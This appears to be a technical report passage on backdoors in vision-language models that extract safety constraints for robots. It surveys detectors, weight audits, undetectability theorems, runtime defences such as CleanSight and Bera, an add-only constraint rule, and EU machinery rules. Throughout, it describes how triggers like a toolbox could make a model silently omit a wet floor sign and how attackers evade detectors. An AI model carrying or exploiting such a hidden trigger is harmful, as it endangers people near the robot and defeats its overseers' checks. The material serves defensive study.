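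None of these tests involved images, but the approach could suit a constraint extractor better than the methods that look for words. The integrator would train Google's own release of Gemma 3 to match the suspect copy on ordinary photographs from the site, then measure how much the two models disagree on photographs with added objects, which the integrator already has if it has run the object test. If the effect on related prompts also holds for images, a blue T-shirt with a different cartoon on it might raise the disagreement even though it does not set off the backdoor. The method might also detect a trigger that works in only 40% of views, which the object test usually misses.

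The photographs for the matching step must not contain the objects that the integrator wants to test. If the trigger appears in them, the clean model may learn the hidden behaviour too, and the disagreement would disappear. The integrator also has to repeat the matching for every suspect model. Haselhorst and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly as much compute as a short training run, which for a model with 27 billion parameters is much more than 100,000 queries take.

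### Detectors for vision-language models

*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AMDET, a backdoor detector for models such as CLIP, which learn to match images with text. It covers only the part of the model that reads text, and the triggers are words. AMDET needs full access to the weights but no knowledge of the training data, the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

When a trigger word appears in a sentence, a backdoored model concentrates on it so heavily that its internal representations of all the other words become alike. AMDET inserts an artificial word, represented as a list of numbers, into ordinary sentences and adjusts the numbers step by step to produce the same effect. If it succeeds, the model contains something that behaves like a trigger. AMDET took about five minutes per model on one consumer graphics card. On 3,600 tampered and honestly fine-tuned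 models, its F1 score, which combines missed backdoors and false alarms, was 89.9%.

Wang and colleagues also found features in OpenAI's official CLIP model that behave like backdoors, although nobody had planted them. AMDET therefore adds a step to distinguish natural features from planted ones by how sharply the effect changes when the numbers change slightly. Any similar search on a constraint extractor would need such a step.

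A detector of text triggers has limited use for CORE because CORE's prompt is fixed. The only text that varies is the class names that reach SAM 3, and the integrator can test each of those on a set of photographs. For the part of a model that processes images, Wang and colleagues point to DECREE, an earlier detector that reconstructs a trigger by searching for an image pattern. They say it performs strongly.

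### An AI agent as auditor

*TrojanMaxxing* is the only one of these studies to look for tampering in complete vision-language models with image triggers. In it, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) show that an attacker can plant a backdoor in such a model cheaply and without training. They then asked a large language model agent whether anybody had edited the tampered models. The agent could read the weights but could not run the models, see any images or compare the weights with a clean copy.

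The agent flagged every tampered model and classified every clean one as unedited. Its notes describe weights that stood out sharply in a few layers while neighbouring layers looked smooth. Some altered weights also pointed directly at particular answers, such as the word "Safe" in models that check whether images are suitable to publish. When the agent found naturally large weights, it checked whether they served a normal function before reaching a verdict.

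The result rests on just seven tampered models, which the researchers made from five originals. Even detecting all seven is compatible with a true detection rate of only about 65%. If the clean models were the five originals, the true false-alarm rate could be over 40%.

Nobody tried to hide the tampering from the auditor either. The edits had to keep the models accurate on clean images and make the trigger work, but there was no penalty for leaving suspicious weights. They also changed less than 0.03% of the weights, and such concentrated changes are easier to spot than the diffuse ones that training leaves. Khilar's results suggest how much the outcome can change when an attacker knows what the inspector checks. The triggers were faint patterns spread over the image, so the study provides no evidence about physical objects used as triggers.

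This kind of audit still appeals to integrators because they don't need to guess the trigger or have a trusted base model. But if a copy is supposed to be identical to the developer's release, comparing their hashes is simpler and would have exposed all these edits.

### Whether compression removes a backdoor

CORE runs its model at 4 bits, so it would benefit if rounding the weights destroyed a backdoor. Dabholkar and colleagues tested this on six of the seven tampered models, using 50 images or image-and-text examples for each. The table covers the four models that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 edited. "Answers kept" is the share of clean inputs on which the tampered model agreed with the untampered one at the same precision.

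| Tampered model | Backdoor works at 4 bits | Answers kept at 4 bits | Backdoor works at 8 bits | Answers kept at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 100% | at least 98% | 100% | 98% |
| PaliGemma | 96% | 74% | 0% | 39% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0% | 78% | 0% | 2% |
| QwenGuard 1.2 | 0% | 98% | not measurable | 0% |

The other two models, which Claude Mythos 5.2 had edited, stopped working at 4-bit precision. One rated every image safe, and the other produced only malformed answers.

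Dabholkar and colleagues conclude that compression either leaves the backdoor working or ruins the model. Most cases fit that conclusion, but QwenGuard at 4 bits lost its backdoor and kept almost all its clean answers. An integrator cannot rely on compression to remove a backdoor, because without the trigger they cannot tell a model that lost its backdoor from one that kept it, as ShieldGemma did.

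The untampered originals still worked at both precisions, so the edits caused the damage in the broken models. This suggests an easy check. If a downloaded model fails badly after a standard conversion but the developer's release still works after the same conversion, the integrator should find out what changed in the weights. This check would not catch a model like ShieldGemma.

### Why a list of words is easier to search than a room

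Most of the successful methods rely at some point on a language model's finite vocabulary. Khilar can score all 49,152 tokens because the list comes with the model. There would be about 2.4 billion two-token phrases, but finding one token of the trigger is usually enough to guess the rest. Even in text, this works only for triggers that are fixed phrases. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that triggers can also depend on the content of a document, the available tools or a whole conversation, which creates too many combinations to test.

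Unlike text, which has tokens, images have no natural units that an integrator could check one at a time. Gemma 3 receives a grid of pixel values, and the pixels that make up a toolbox change with distance, angle and light, so the integrator cannot search every possible object and view.

One imperfect way around this is for the integrator to list possible trigger objects and score each one. In Khilar's formula, x(k) could stand for the activations that a photograph of object k produces in the trusted base model, and the score would then show which objects the supplier's training had affected most. None of these studies tested this. It would be much faster than testing every object beside every hazard, because each photograph would need only one pass through the trusted model. But like the object test, it would miss any trigger that is not on the list.

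The other way is to search the pixels directly. Pixel values can change gradually, so a program can start with a random pattern and keep adjusting it until the hazard disappears from the model's answer. This search is easier for the integrator than for somebody auditing a chatbot, because the integrator already knows to look for a hazard that the model leaves out. But the same search also works on models without a backdoor, since computed stickers can fool a network nobody has tampered with. The integrator would have to run it on the developer's release too, and judge whether the suspect model's pattern was suspiciously easy to find by comparison. Even if the trigger is a toolbox, the search may return a smear of colours that no one would recognise as one.

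### What an integrator could use today

The table lists what each inspection needs and how it might help with a robot like the one that runs CORE.

| Inspection | What the integrator needs | Tried on image triggers | Use for a constraint extractor now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase scanner | Model files | No | Only where users can add their own text |
| Weight scores for each token | Base model and about five clean copies | No | None yet at this size |
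| Comparison with the base model | Both models at full precision | No | Shows which parts changed and suggests topics to test |
| Reference trained to match | A clean public model and ordinary inputs | No | Worth a trial where the stakes justify the cost |
| AI agent reading weights | Model weights | Yes, faint patterns only | A quick extra check on any download |

The simplest useful inspection is to subtract the base model's weights from the supplier's and see which parts have changed. If the supplier says it fine-tuned only the language part, the vision encoder should be identical to the base model's, and any difference contradicts that claim. The integrator can ask why the weights changed without understanding what the changes do, and an honest supplier can usually answer.

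After that, an integrator can have an AI agent read the weights and run a published model-diffing tool, whose code Petrowitsch and colleagues have released. If the results include suspicious words, such as "toolbox" in a model meant to recognise floor signs, the integrator should first photograph the objects they name beside real hazards. Even a weak signal is useful, because checking a false lead takes only a few hundred queries.

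The phrase scanner is more useful for robots that accept spoken rules, as Feng and colleagues' system does. The scanner cannot access the weights of the hosted model they used, but an integrator who switched to a downloaded model could scan it for trigger phrases before any user spoke to the robot.

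## Whether a backdoor can be made undetectable

Khilar and Petrowitsch and colleagues both defeated their own detectors by training models to avoid them. A better detector might catch those models, and a better attack might then defeat that detector. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, proves that if a standard cryptographic assumption is true, some backdoors stay hidden from every practical test, including tests nobody has invented yet.

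### What the 2022 theorems say

The paper's example is a bank that pays another company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few unimportant details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan. The bank checks the model on ordinary applications and finds nothing wrong.

Suppose a tester receives either an honest model or a tampered one, with equal probability, and has to say which. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test does noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n³, rather than exponentially, such as 2ⁿ. The tester may know exactly how the attack works and lack only the key.

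The theorem covers any classifier if the tester can only send inputs and read the answers. The hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains a valid digital signature. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of the key can produce one, so a tester would have to forge one to see the behaviour. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist. This is unproven, but most of modern cryptography depends on it. The construction does not hide the part of the network that checks signatures, so a tester who reads the weights might notice it.

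The theorem for testers who can read the weights is much narrower. It covers networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers. Even with all the weights and the training data, an efficient tester cannot tell a tampered network from a clean one, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. For a second type of network, the proof relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, a statistical problem. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the lattice version with ordinary numerical software, and their statistical tests found no difference between tampered and clean models.

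### Whether the theorems apply to a robot's model

Constructions for undetectable backdoors make testing a downloaded model pointless only if suppliers can use them, they work in large vision-language models, and they can produce the behaviour an attacker wants from a robot.

A supplier who publishes a model controls its weights and the random numbers used in training, and could use them to make a backdoor undetectable. Somebody who only contributes poisoned examples to a shared dataset could not make one undetectable. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves this for attackers whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. If training can install the rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

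Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the secret was a single position in the text, but both stayed at chance when the secret was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem.

This result is less useful to an integrator than it seems, because the defender needs examples of triggered inputs. An integrator who has never seen the backdoor activate has no such examples, and a rule that is easy to learn from examples can be hard to discover without them.

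Whether the constructions work in large models depends on what the tester can see. The query-only theorem covers classifiers, which choose between fixed answers, but there is no obvious reason the same idea would fail in a model that writes text. For testers who can read the weights, the proofs now cover more realistic networks, but not one like Gemma 3. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but only if they contain programs scrambled by a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation, which is still far too slow for practical use.

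*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a proof that covers pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers, which many vision-language models use to read images. The attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time on a standard set of small photographs, and its average success rate on traffic signs was 61% to 75%. The vision transformers lost less than 1.5 points of accuracy on clean images, while other networks lost up to 9. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

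The proof shows that the best efficient test approaches guessing as the network's layers grow wider, but not how close it gets at any particular width. It also shows only that the tampered model is hard to tell apart from a copy of the original with random noise added. An integrator who has the developer's release would see that both differ from it. If the supplied copy is supposed to be identical, a hash comparison is enough to reveal the change. If the supplier says it fine-tuned the model, changes that look like random noise in a few places would at least call for an explanation.

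In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove a stronger form of undetectability, which holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. Their proof covers networks with many layers, but the first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the remaining layers must roughly preserve distances. Large vision-language models are not normally built this way.

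The table compares what each construction would require of somebody attacking a robot.

| Construction | What the tester can see | What activates it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature (2022) | Answers only | A valid signature in the input | Any behaviour the attacker chooses |
| Random features (2022) | All weights | A fixed change to the input numbers | Reverses a yes-or-no answer |
| Choudhary and colleagues | All weights | A faint pattern over the whole image | Gives a label the attacker chose |
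| Bogdanov and colleagues | All weights | A fixed change to the input numbers | Makes two very different inputs give almost the same output |

None of these constructions would be convenient for an attacker who wants a robot to overlook a wet floor sign when a toolbox is in view. The signature construction could produce that behaviour, but the camera would have to capture the signature exactly. Error-correcting codes can make it tolerate some noise, but a new angle or distance changes most of the pixels. The other three require someone to change the data between the camera and the model, and a person with that access doesn't need a backdoor.

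An undetectable backdoor can also be weak. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in the 2022 lattice construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides.

### The argument from breadth

The triggers in the camera experiments are very different from those in the proofs. This suggests an objection to the pessimistic reading of the theorems, though nobody has proved it.

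A physical trigger has to work from several distances and angles and in different light. It therefore covers an enormous number of images, and a tester has to find only one of them. If a tester photographs 100,000 kinds of object beside one hazard, with ten views of each, the million queries take about 47 days on one processor at 4.1 seconds per answer. Guessing a 128-bit secret at the same speed would take more than 10³¹ years. If the trigger is an ordinary object, the tester can find it by working through a catalogue, so the backdoor is not undetectable in the sense of the theorem.

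Khilar cites a proof that a backdoor necessarily reduces a model's performance on clean data, and that the reduction grows as the trigger becomes more common in that data.

A trigger can work from every angle and still be hard to find if it works only when several conditions hold at once, such as five particular objects being in view. A list of 500 ordinary objects contains about 255 billion sets of five, and testing each set once would take about 33,000 years on one processor. Hiding a trigger this way requires no cryptography. A picture drawn by the attacker would also be missing from every catalogue, even if it were easy to recognise from any side.

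Narrow conditions, however, make the attack less reliable. If a trigger requires five objects and the model recognises each one 90% of the time, with independent errors, it recognises all five only 59% of the time. At 80% each, it recognises all five 33% of the time. Trained models also tend to respond to parts of a trigger or to things that resemble it, so a tester may notice odd behaviour without assembling the full set. The argument from breadth is therefore good for triggers that consist of one ordinary object but weaker for combinations, where detection depends on how precisely the attacker can train the condition.

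Inspecting a vision-language model's weights may not reveal a backdoor. The model already recognises toolboxes, so a backdoor may only have to connect that ability to omitting a safety constraint. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* argues more generally that an attacker can use directions a modern network has already learned instead of adding new structure. The paper conjectures that nobody can tell these directions from harmless ones.

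### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user might be able to remove a backdoor that no test can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands without first checking for germs.

The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) and is wrong on 15% of inputs. To find 17 + 25, a user picks a random number, say 30, and asks the program for 17 + 30, which is 47, and for 25 − 30, which is 95 modulo 100. The user then asks for 47 + 95, which gives 42. Because the questions are random, an attacker who made the program fail on 17 + 25 gains nothing. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result gives the correct sum almost every time.

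Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work for some machine-learning tasks. The user needs to know only that the model is accurate on average, which is easy to check. But the true answers must follow a suitable pattern, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs. Another of their methods covers functions with a few dominant components, such as shallow decision trees.

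Hazard recognition has no known pattern of this kind. Nobody knows how to answer "is there a wet floor sign in this picture?" by combining the answers to questions about random pictures. The method is a promising research direction, but an integrator cannot use it on a constraint extractor today.

A simpler defence, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the input several times and combines the answers. The 2022 paper proves that this neutralises a backdoor whose trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger change. A toolbox in the picture is a very large change, and enough noise to hide it would also hide the sign. Goldwasser and colleagues add that a malicious supplier can corrupt the answers for a whole group of similar inputs, so that averaging over them returns the wrong answer.

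Further training is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor either. The 2022 paper shows how to rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but ordinary training leaves its weights unchanged. An integrator could not remove the backdoor by training such a model, but would probably notice that it never improves. Training on 1% of the original data cut the success rate of Choudhary and colleagues' backdoors from 60.8% to 21.9% in one case and left it above 99% in two others.

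### When checking each input can work

A defender could try to detect whether a given input is a trigger, rather than whether the model has a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses an honest model, and a trigger is then drawn at random. The attacker produces a tampered model that differs from the honest one on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input or the tampered model with its trigger, and has to say which.

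With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of being right is roughly

1 − VC × ε

up to a constant factor, and never less than one half. VC stands for the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs on which models of this type can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. The defender predicts the honest answer from the model's answers to other inputs and compares it with the actual one. Rare deviations help, because they leave the other answers trustworthy. So the rarity that hides a trigger from an acceptance test makes this defence easier.

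The VC dimension of a large network is usually at least as large as its number of parameters. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the defender would therefore need tens of billions of sample answers, and ε would have to be well below one in 27 billion. Christiano and colleagues also show, again under cryptographic assumptions, that defenders with realistic computing power cannot protect general programs of moderate size. These defenders can protect simpler models, such as decision trees.

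The requirement that the trigger be chosen at random is also hard to meet for a robot, because the attacker chooses the trigger object, such as a toolbox. Without this requirement, defence is impossible in general, because if two models differ on a single input, nothing about the models themselves shows which is the original.

### What a testing company could certify

If one-way functions exist, no efficient series of queries can certify that an arbitrary model from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor. For testers who can also read the weights, there is no known method for certifying that a model like Gemma 3 is free of backdoors, though no proof yet rules one out.

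A company could honestly certify something narrower, for example that with the model file of a given hash, none of 500 listed objects caused the model to omit any of 20 hazards in the views tested. It could add that a comparison with the base model found no unexplained changes. Such tests can still be useful despite the theorems, because the backdoors in the experiments came from ordinary training and had triggers that a tester could photograph or type.

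Somebody who can repeat the training could certify more, but only if the random numbers used in it can be trusted. The 2022 theorem shows that a supplier who tampered only with those numbers could publish them with the data and code, and anybody who repeated the training would get the same backdoored model. The integrator, or a third party the supplier doesn't control, should therefore choose the seed from which a standard program generates the numbers.

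## Checks while the robot runs, and limits on what the model may decide

No test can certify a model like Gemma 3 as free of backdoors, so an integrator has to plan for one that activates after installation. Software on the robot can check each picture for signs of a trigger and react before the robot moves. The integrator can also limit what the model's answers can change, so that an undetected trigger does less harm.

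### Image regions that take attention from the prompt

A vision-language model cuts a picture into small patches and processes them together with the prompt. For each word it produces, it gives every patch and every earlier word a weight, called attention, which sets how much that item influences the result. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the trigger drew attention away from the prompt in the backdoored models it studied. Blurring or rotating the picture barely weakened most of these backdoors, but spreading the attention evenly over the picture switched them off, even with the trigger still there.

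Their defence, CleanSight, needs no retraining. It looks at three middle layers, where the model combines the picture with the text. For each attention head, a unit that assigns its own attention weights, it computes

r = (attention on the picture) / (attention on the prompt)

From 200 clean pictures it learns the usual mean μ and standard deviation σ of r for every head. For a new picture it adds up the deviations over all the heads:

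d = √( Σ ((r − μ) / σ)² )

If d exceeds its 99th percentile on clean pictures, CleanSight treats the picture as containing a trigger and makes the later layers ignore the patches that received the most attention.

In the main tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, CleanSight cut the success rate of six attacks from 92–100% to 0–5%. It also worked on Qwen3-VL models with up to 32 billion parameters, so size alone should not rule it out for Gemma 3 27B. Zhang and colleagues also trained backdoors to keep their attention pattern close to normal. Some of these became weaker, and CleanSight still cut the success rate of each to 7.4% or less.

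The triggers were all digital changes to the image, such as a small patch in one corner, a faint Hello Kitty picture blended over the whole image or a slight warping, rather than ordinary objects in the scene. The hidden behaviour was always to write "You have been hacked lol", either instead of the normal answer or inside it. The attack that inserted the sentence and kept the rest of the answer intact was harder to stop, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it shifts the model's attention less. Leaving one hazard out of a list changes the answer even less, so it may be harder to detect.

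CleanSight also assumes that the attacker changed only an adapter or the layers that connect the vision encoder to the language model, because comparing the other weights with the official release would reveal any tampering. An integrator who runs someone else's 4-bit conversion cannot make that comparison directly. CORE would need different software too, since Ollama's ordinary interface does not return attention weights.

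### Painting over the trigger

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, describe Bera, a defence for models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. It works in three steps:

1. It compares the numerical description of each image patch with descriptions from successful, trigger-free runs, and marks the outliers.
2. It finds the patches that draw the most attention in the deeper layers and keeps only the outliers that are also in this group.
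3. It masks those patches, and a small network trained on pictures from the robot's own tasks fills the gaps from the surroundings. The robot then acts on the repaired picture.

Bera was tested on real robot arms with two models and four tasks, such as grasping a drinks can and shaking hands. A checkerboard covering 10% of the view triggered the backdoor, which made the arm do something dangerous, such as hit a table. Bera cut the attack success rate from 90–97% to 3–13%. Success without the trigger fell by at most 3.3 points, but that is one trial in 30, so the test could easily have missed a larger loss. After the repair, one of the models completed 74% of its tasks with the trigger present, against 86% on clean pictures.

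Bera's tests also included an ordinary object, a red bottle cap, which was harder to remove than the checkerboard or a circular block. Li and colleagues attributed this to how well the cap fitted the scene. A toolbox fits a hospital corridor at least as well, so it may also be hard to remove.

A repair like this could be dangerous in a constraint extractor. A wet floor sign is brightly coloured, rare in the reference pictures and likely to attract attention, so Bera might mark the sign as suspicious and paint floor over it. CleanSight could similarly make the model ignore the patches that show the sign. A safer way to use either method is to run the model on both the original and the repaired picture and enforce every unsafe region in either answer. This doubles the answering time for flagged pictures, and CORE gets only two or three answers on a normal approach.

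### Training against small patches

*A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that applies earlier, during fine-tuning. It pairs each training picture with a copy in which a random patch, covering 1% to 5% of the area, is blank, noisy or scrambled. Many backdoored models give the same fixed reply to both versions, while a normal caption varies a little, so the training penalises output probabilities that match too closely. Two further penalties keep the model's internal representations of the two pictures similar and discourage overconfident answers.

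Across two image collections, attack success fell from 95–99% to 27–61%, depending on the attack. On clean images from one collection, a standard captioning score dropped from 98.9 to 89.4. All the image triggers were digital, and an attack counted as successful if the word "banana" appeared in the answer. Training takes about twice as much computation, but the finished model runs at its usual speed. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the method does little for models already in use, so it would mainly help an integrator who fine-tunes on shared images.

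The method may not suit hazard lists. A photograph has many good captions, but a corridor with one wet floor sign has roughly one correct list of regions, and a small patch elsewhere in the picture should not change it. Penalizing matching answers would push the model away from the consistency a safety filter needs.

The closest test with an everyday object, *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), used different defences. The attack on a simulated robot arm was triggered by a popcorn container in view plus the word "magic" in the instruction. When random noise was added to the picture, the attack still succeeded about 75% of the time. Putting a protective sentence before the instruction stopped the attack completely, but the arm then failed every ordinary task as well.

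### What a false alarm costs

In several of Zhang and colleagues' tests, CleanSight raised false alarms on between 0% and 8% of clean pictures. At 4.4 seconds per answer, CORE's model gives about 800 answers an hour, so a false alarm rate of 1% would mean about eight alarms an hour and a rate of 8% about 65. If the robot stopped for ten seconds at each alarm, it would lose a little over a minute an hour at 1% and about 11 minutes at 8%. Staff are unlikely to answer 65 alarms an hour, and they will stop looking at the pictures if they learn that the alarms are usually false.

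Letting CleanSight handle every alarm silently avoids the stops but makes some answers worse. In a test where it removed patches from every picture, flagged or not, accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 9 to 14 points. For CORE, a less disruptive reaction would be to discard the safe points from a flagged picture and keep the unsafe ones. The robot could keep moving over floor that earlier pictures had shown to be safe, and would stop only where the map had no other evidence.

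### When a constraint vanishes

An integrator can also run checks without access to the model's internals. Suppose CORE's model reports a wet floor sign, then leaves it out of its next answer after a toolbox comes into view. If the sign is still visible, the robot can treat that answer as suspect.

To find out whether the sign is still there, the software can keep prompting SAM 3 to find every hazard the vision-language model has named in the last few minutes. The depth camera can confirm that an object of the right size still stands in the same place. Neither check depends on the vision-language model that stopped reporting the sign.

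Stopping at the first omission would cause needless stops because models without a backdoor also miss hazards. If errors are independent, at Gemma 3's error rate of 15%, a hazard would appear in one answer and be missing from the next on about a quarter of approaches with three answers. It is better for the software to keep the old constraint on the map and take more pictures. It could call a person only after three omissions in a row while the sign is still visible. For a given set of three answers, a model without a backdoor would omit the sign from all of them about 0.3% of the time, and a backdoor that works 95% of the time would do so 86% of the time. Three answers take about 13 seconds, during which the constraint stays in force. The call should include a picture of whatever had just come into view, so that the integrator has an object to try in the two-round test.

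This check does nothing if the toolbox is beside the sign from the start, because the model never reports the sign and no constraint vanishes. An attacker would probably set the scene up that way. To cover this case, the software can run SAM 3 on every picture with a fixed list of hazards, such as cones, barrier tape, forklifts and wet floor signs, regardless of the vision-language model's answer. If SAM 3 finds a sign that the answer does not mention, the robot adds the buffer. If the answer mentions a sign and SAM 3 returns no pixels for it, the robot stops, which also gives some protection against a tampered segmentation network. An attacker would need a backdoor in each network, triggered by the same object, to hide the sign from both checks. The list covers only hazards that somebody thought of in advance, so detecting unforeseen hazards, which is the reason for using a vision-language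 model, still depends on that model alone.

### Letting the model add restrictions but never remove them

Under an add-only rule, CORE's model would supply only the unsafe regions B₁, B₂ and so on, and the safe ground G would come from a source that the model cannot change:

safe set = G ∖ (B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ …)

Subtracting regions cannot enlarge a set, so the safe set stays inside G whatever the model outputs. This holds for any trigger, including one that no test could find.

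The source of G needs care because CORE's own model labels the floor as safe. G could come from a surveyed map on which a person has marked the floor, minus anything that a laser scanner or depth camera currently detects as an obstacle. The map keeps the robot off the grass, and the live sensors keep it away from a pallet left there after the survey. The table shows how the rule changes the outcome when a trigger is present from the first picture.

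| What the trigger causes | CORE as published | With the add-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model lists grass as safe | The grass opens | The grass stays closed |
| The floor mask covers a pallet and no unsafe region does | The robot may drive into the pallet | The live sensors keep the robot away |
| The model omits a wet floor sign | The floor around the sign opens | The same |
| The model omits a line of cones | The aisle opens | The same, unless somebody has closed it on the map |
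| The model marks the whole corridor unsafe | The robot stops or turns back | The same |

The rule therefore stops region relabelling but not hazard omission. When the model omits the sign, the robot has only its baseline protection, and the geometric baseline in CORE's tests prevented none of the context-dependent violations. The integrator still gains a known worst case, since the robot behaves no worse than it would without the model. That helps only if the integrator would accept the robot without the model in that building. Anyone who lets it into a busier ward because the model scored well loses this benefit.

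The baseline can do more than avoid obstacles. Cleaners could close a wet corridor in the software that manages the robots, or put out signs with radio tags that the robot detects directly. Forklifts can carry transmitters, and the robot can keep a fixed distance from anything that moves, whether or not it is a person. Each measure handles one foreseeable hazard and works even if the vision-language model leaves that hazard out.

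Ravichandran and colleagues assume that the model never adds a restriction where the robot is already standing. If it did, the filter would make the robot move. With CORE's settings, a robot 1 metre inside a newly forbidden region would have to head for the nearest safe edge at 0.25 metres per second or faster, and standing still would break the condition. The shortest way out might cross a kerb or other ground outside G. A backdoor that only added restrictions could therefore send the robot somewhere dangerous, so the software should override the filter and stop the robot whenever a new restriction covers its position. CORE makes the problem less likely by ignoring points closer than 3 metres.

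### What the rule costs in usefulness

CORE is meant to let a robot work without a map of its surroundings, and the add-only rule gives that up. This matters little in a warehouse or hospital, where somebody can mark the floor once, but a robot that inspects unfamiliar sites loses most of its value. New walkways also stay closed until somebody updates the map, and the map needs margins to allow for errors in the robot's estimate of its position. A margin of half a metre on each side of a path 1.5 metres wide leaves half a metre, about the width of a small robot.

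The model can still reduce the work of surveying. On a first supervised visit, it could propose safe surfaces, and a person could check each one against the photographs before adding it to G. A trigger that appeared after that visit could not add surfaces to G. The risk is that the person approves a surface too quickly, particularly where grass and pavement meet.

The rule also needs a way to lift old restrictions. If the model can never reopen a region it has closed, false alarms will build up until the robot has nowhere to go. But if it can, a trigger that appears later will make it reopen regions that should stay closed. One compromise is to lift a restriction only when a person agrees or when SAM 3 and the depth camera both detect that the sign is gone. Even an untampered model will sometimes close a route for no reason, as CORE did in one of its 30 safe trials. At that rate, a robot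 making 100 trips a day would get stuck about three times a day.

Experiments with a robot arm suggest that caution does not always make a robot less useful. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter called KNOWS, which treats every object in the scene as an obstacle except the one the arm is reaching for. The filter identifies that target by reading one attention head of the model that drives the arm. If the two leading candidates score too close together, it treats both as obstacles. If no safe movement exists, the arm makes an emergency stop.

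In simulation, KNOWS reduced collisions in all 12 test settings. In seven of them, the arm completed more tasks than it did without a filter, presumably because collisions had been causing failures. In the other five it completed fewer, with the largest drop from 86.5% to 66.5%.

KNOWS departs from the add-only rule in one place, where it uses the model's attention to remove the target from the list of obstacles. A tampered model could therefore remove a vase's protection by attending to it. Park and colleagues did not test tampered models, and their filter covers the gripper but not the rest of the arm.

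### What machinery rules require of a safety function

A safety function is a function whose failure immediately raises the risk of injury, such as a laser scanner stopping a robot when somebody steps in front of it. If an integrator relies on a constraint extractor to prevent injuries, the extractor also performs a safety function, and the rules for safety functions apply to it.

These rules will change in the European Union on 20 January 2027, when Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, replaces Directive 2006/42/EC. Some older guides give 14 January, but a list from the consultancy IBF Solutions shows the correction. A Northern Ireland Assembly document on a 2026 amendment to the Regulation that also applies there gives the later date too. Member states may not block the sale of robots that reached the market under the old Directive before 20 January 2027.

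Annex III of the Regulation sets the essential safety requirements. Section 1.1.9 requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. Section 1.2.1 requires that control systems withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties and that errors in the control logic not create a hazard. Manufacturers must also be able to trace which versions of the safety software went onto a machine. According to IBF Solutions, industry representatives wanted to delay section 1.1.9 and part of 1.2.1 until 11 December 2027, partly because a supporting standard was late. Tampering with a model in a robot's safety system is the kind of corruption these sections address, so the hash and the saved copy of the tested model become part of the evidence of compliance.

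For control systems with "self-evolving behaviour", section 1.2.1 also requires that the machine not act beyond its defined task and movement space. The surveyed ground G in the add-only rule would be a natural definition of that space. Machine-learning systems of this kind that perform safety functions also need an assessment by an independent body. It is debatable whether "self-evolving behaviour" covers a model like Gemma 3, whose weights stay fixed after installation. The essential requirements apply either way, but an integrator should settle the question with the assessor early.

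The EU's AI Act adds little for machinery at present. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since July 2026, moved machinery out of the part of the Act that imposes technical requirements directly. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. According to the Council of the EU, the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI built into other products apply from the same date. Until the Commission's text exists, manufacturers may rely on suitable standards written for the AI Act, but EUROGIP stresses that the essential safety requirements still apply.

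Robot makers usually show compliance through technical standards. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots in part 1 and the installations built around them in part 2. Hospital delivery robots fall under other standards, which take a similar approach to safety functions. For many of an industrial robot's safety functions, the usual target is performance level d, a grade from ISO 13849-1 that allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

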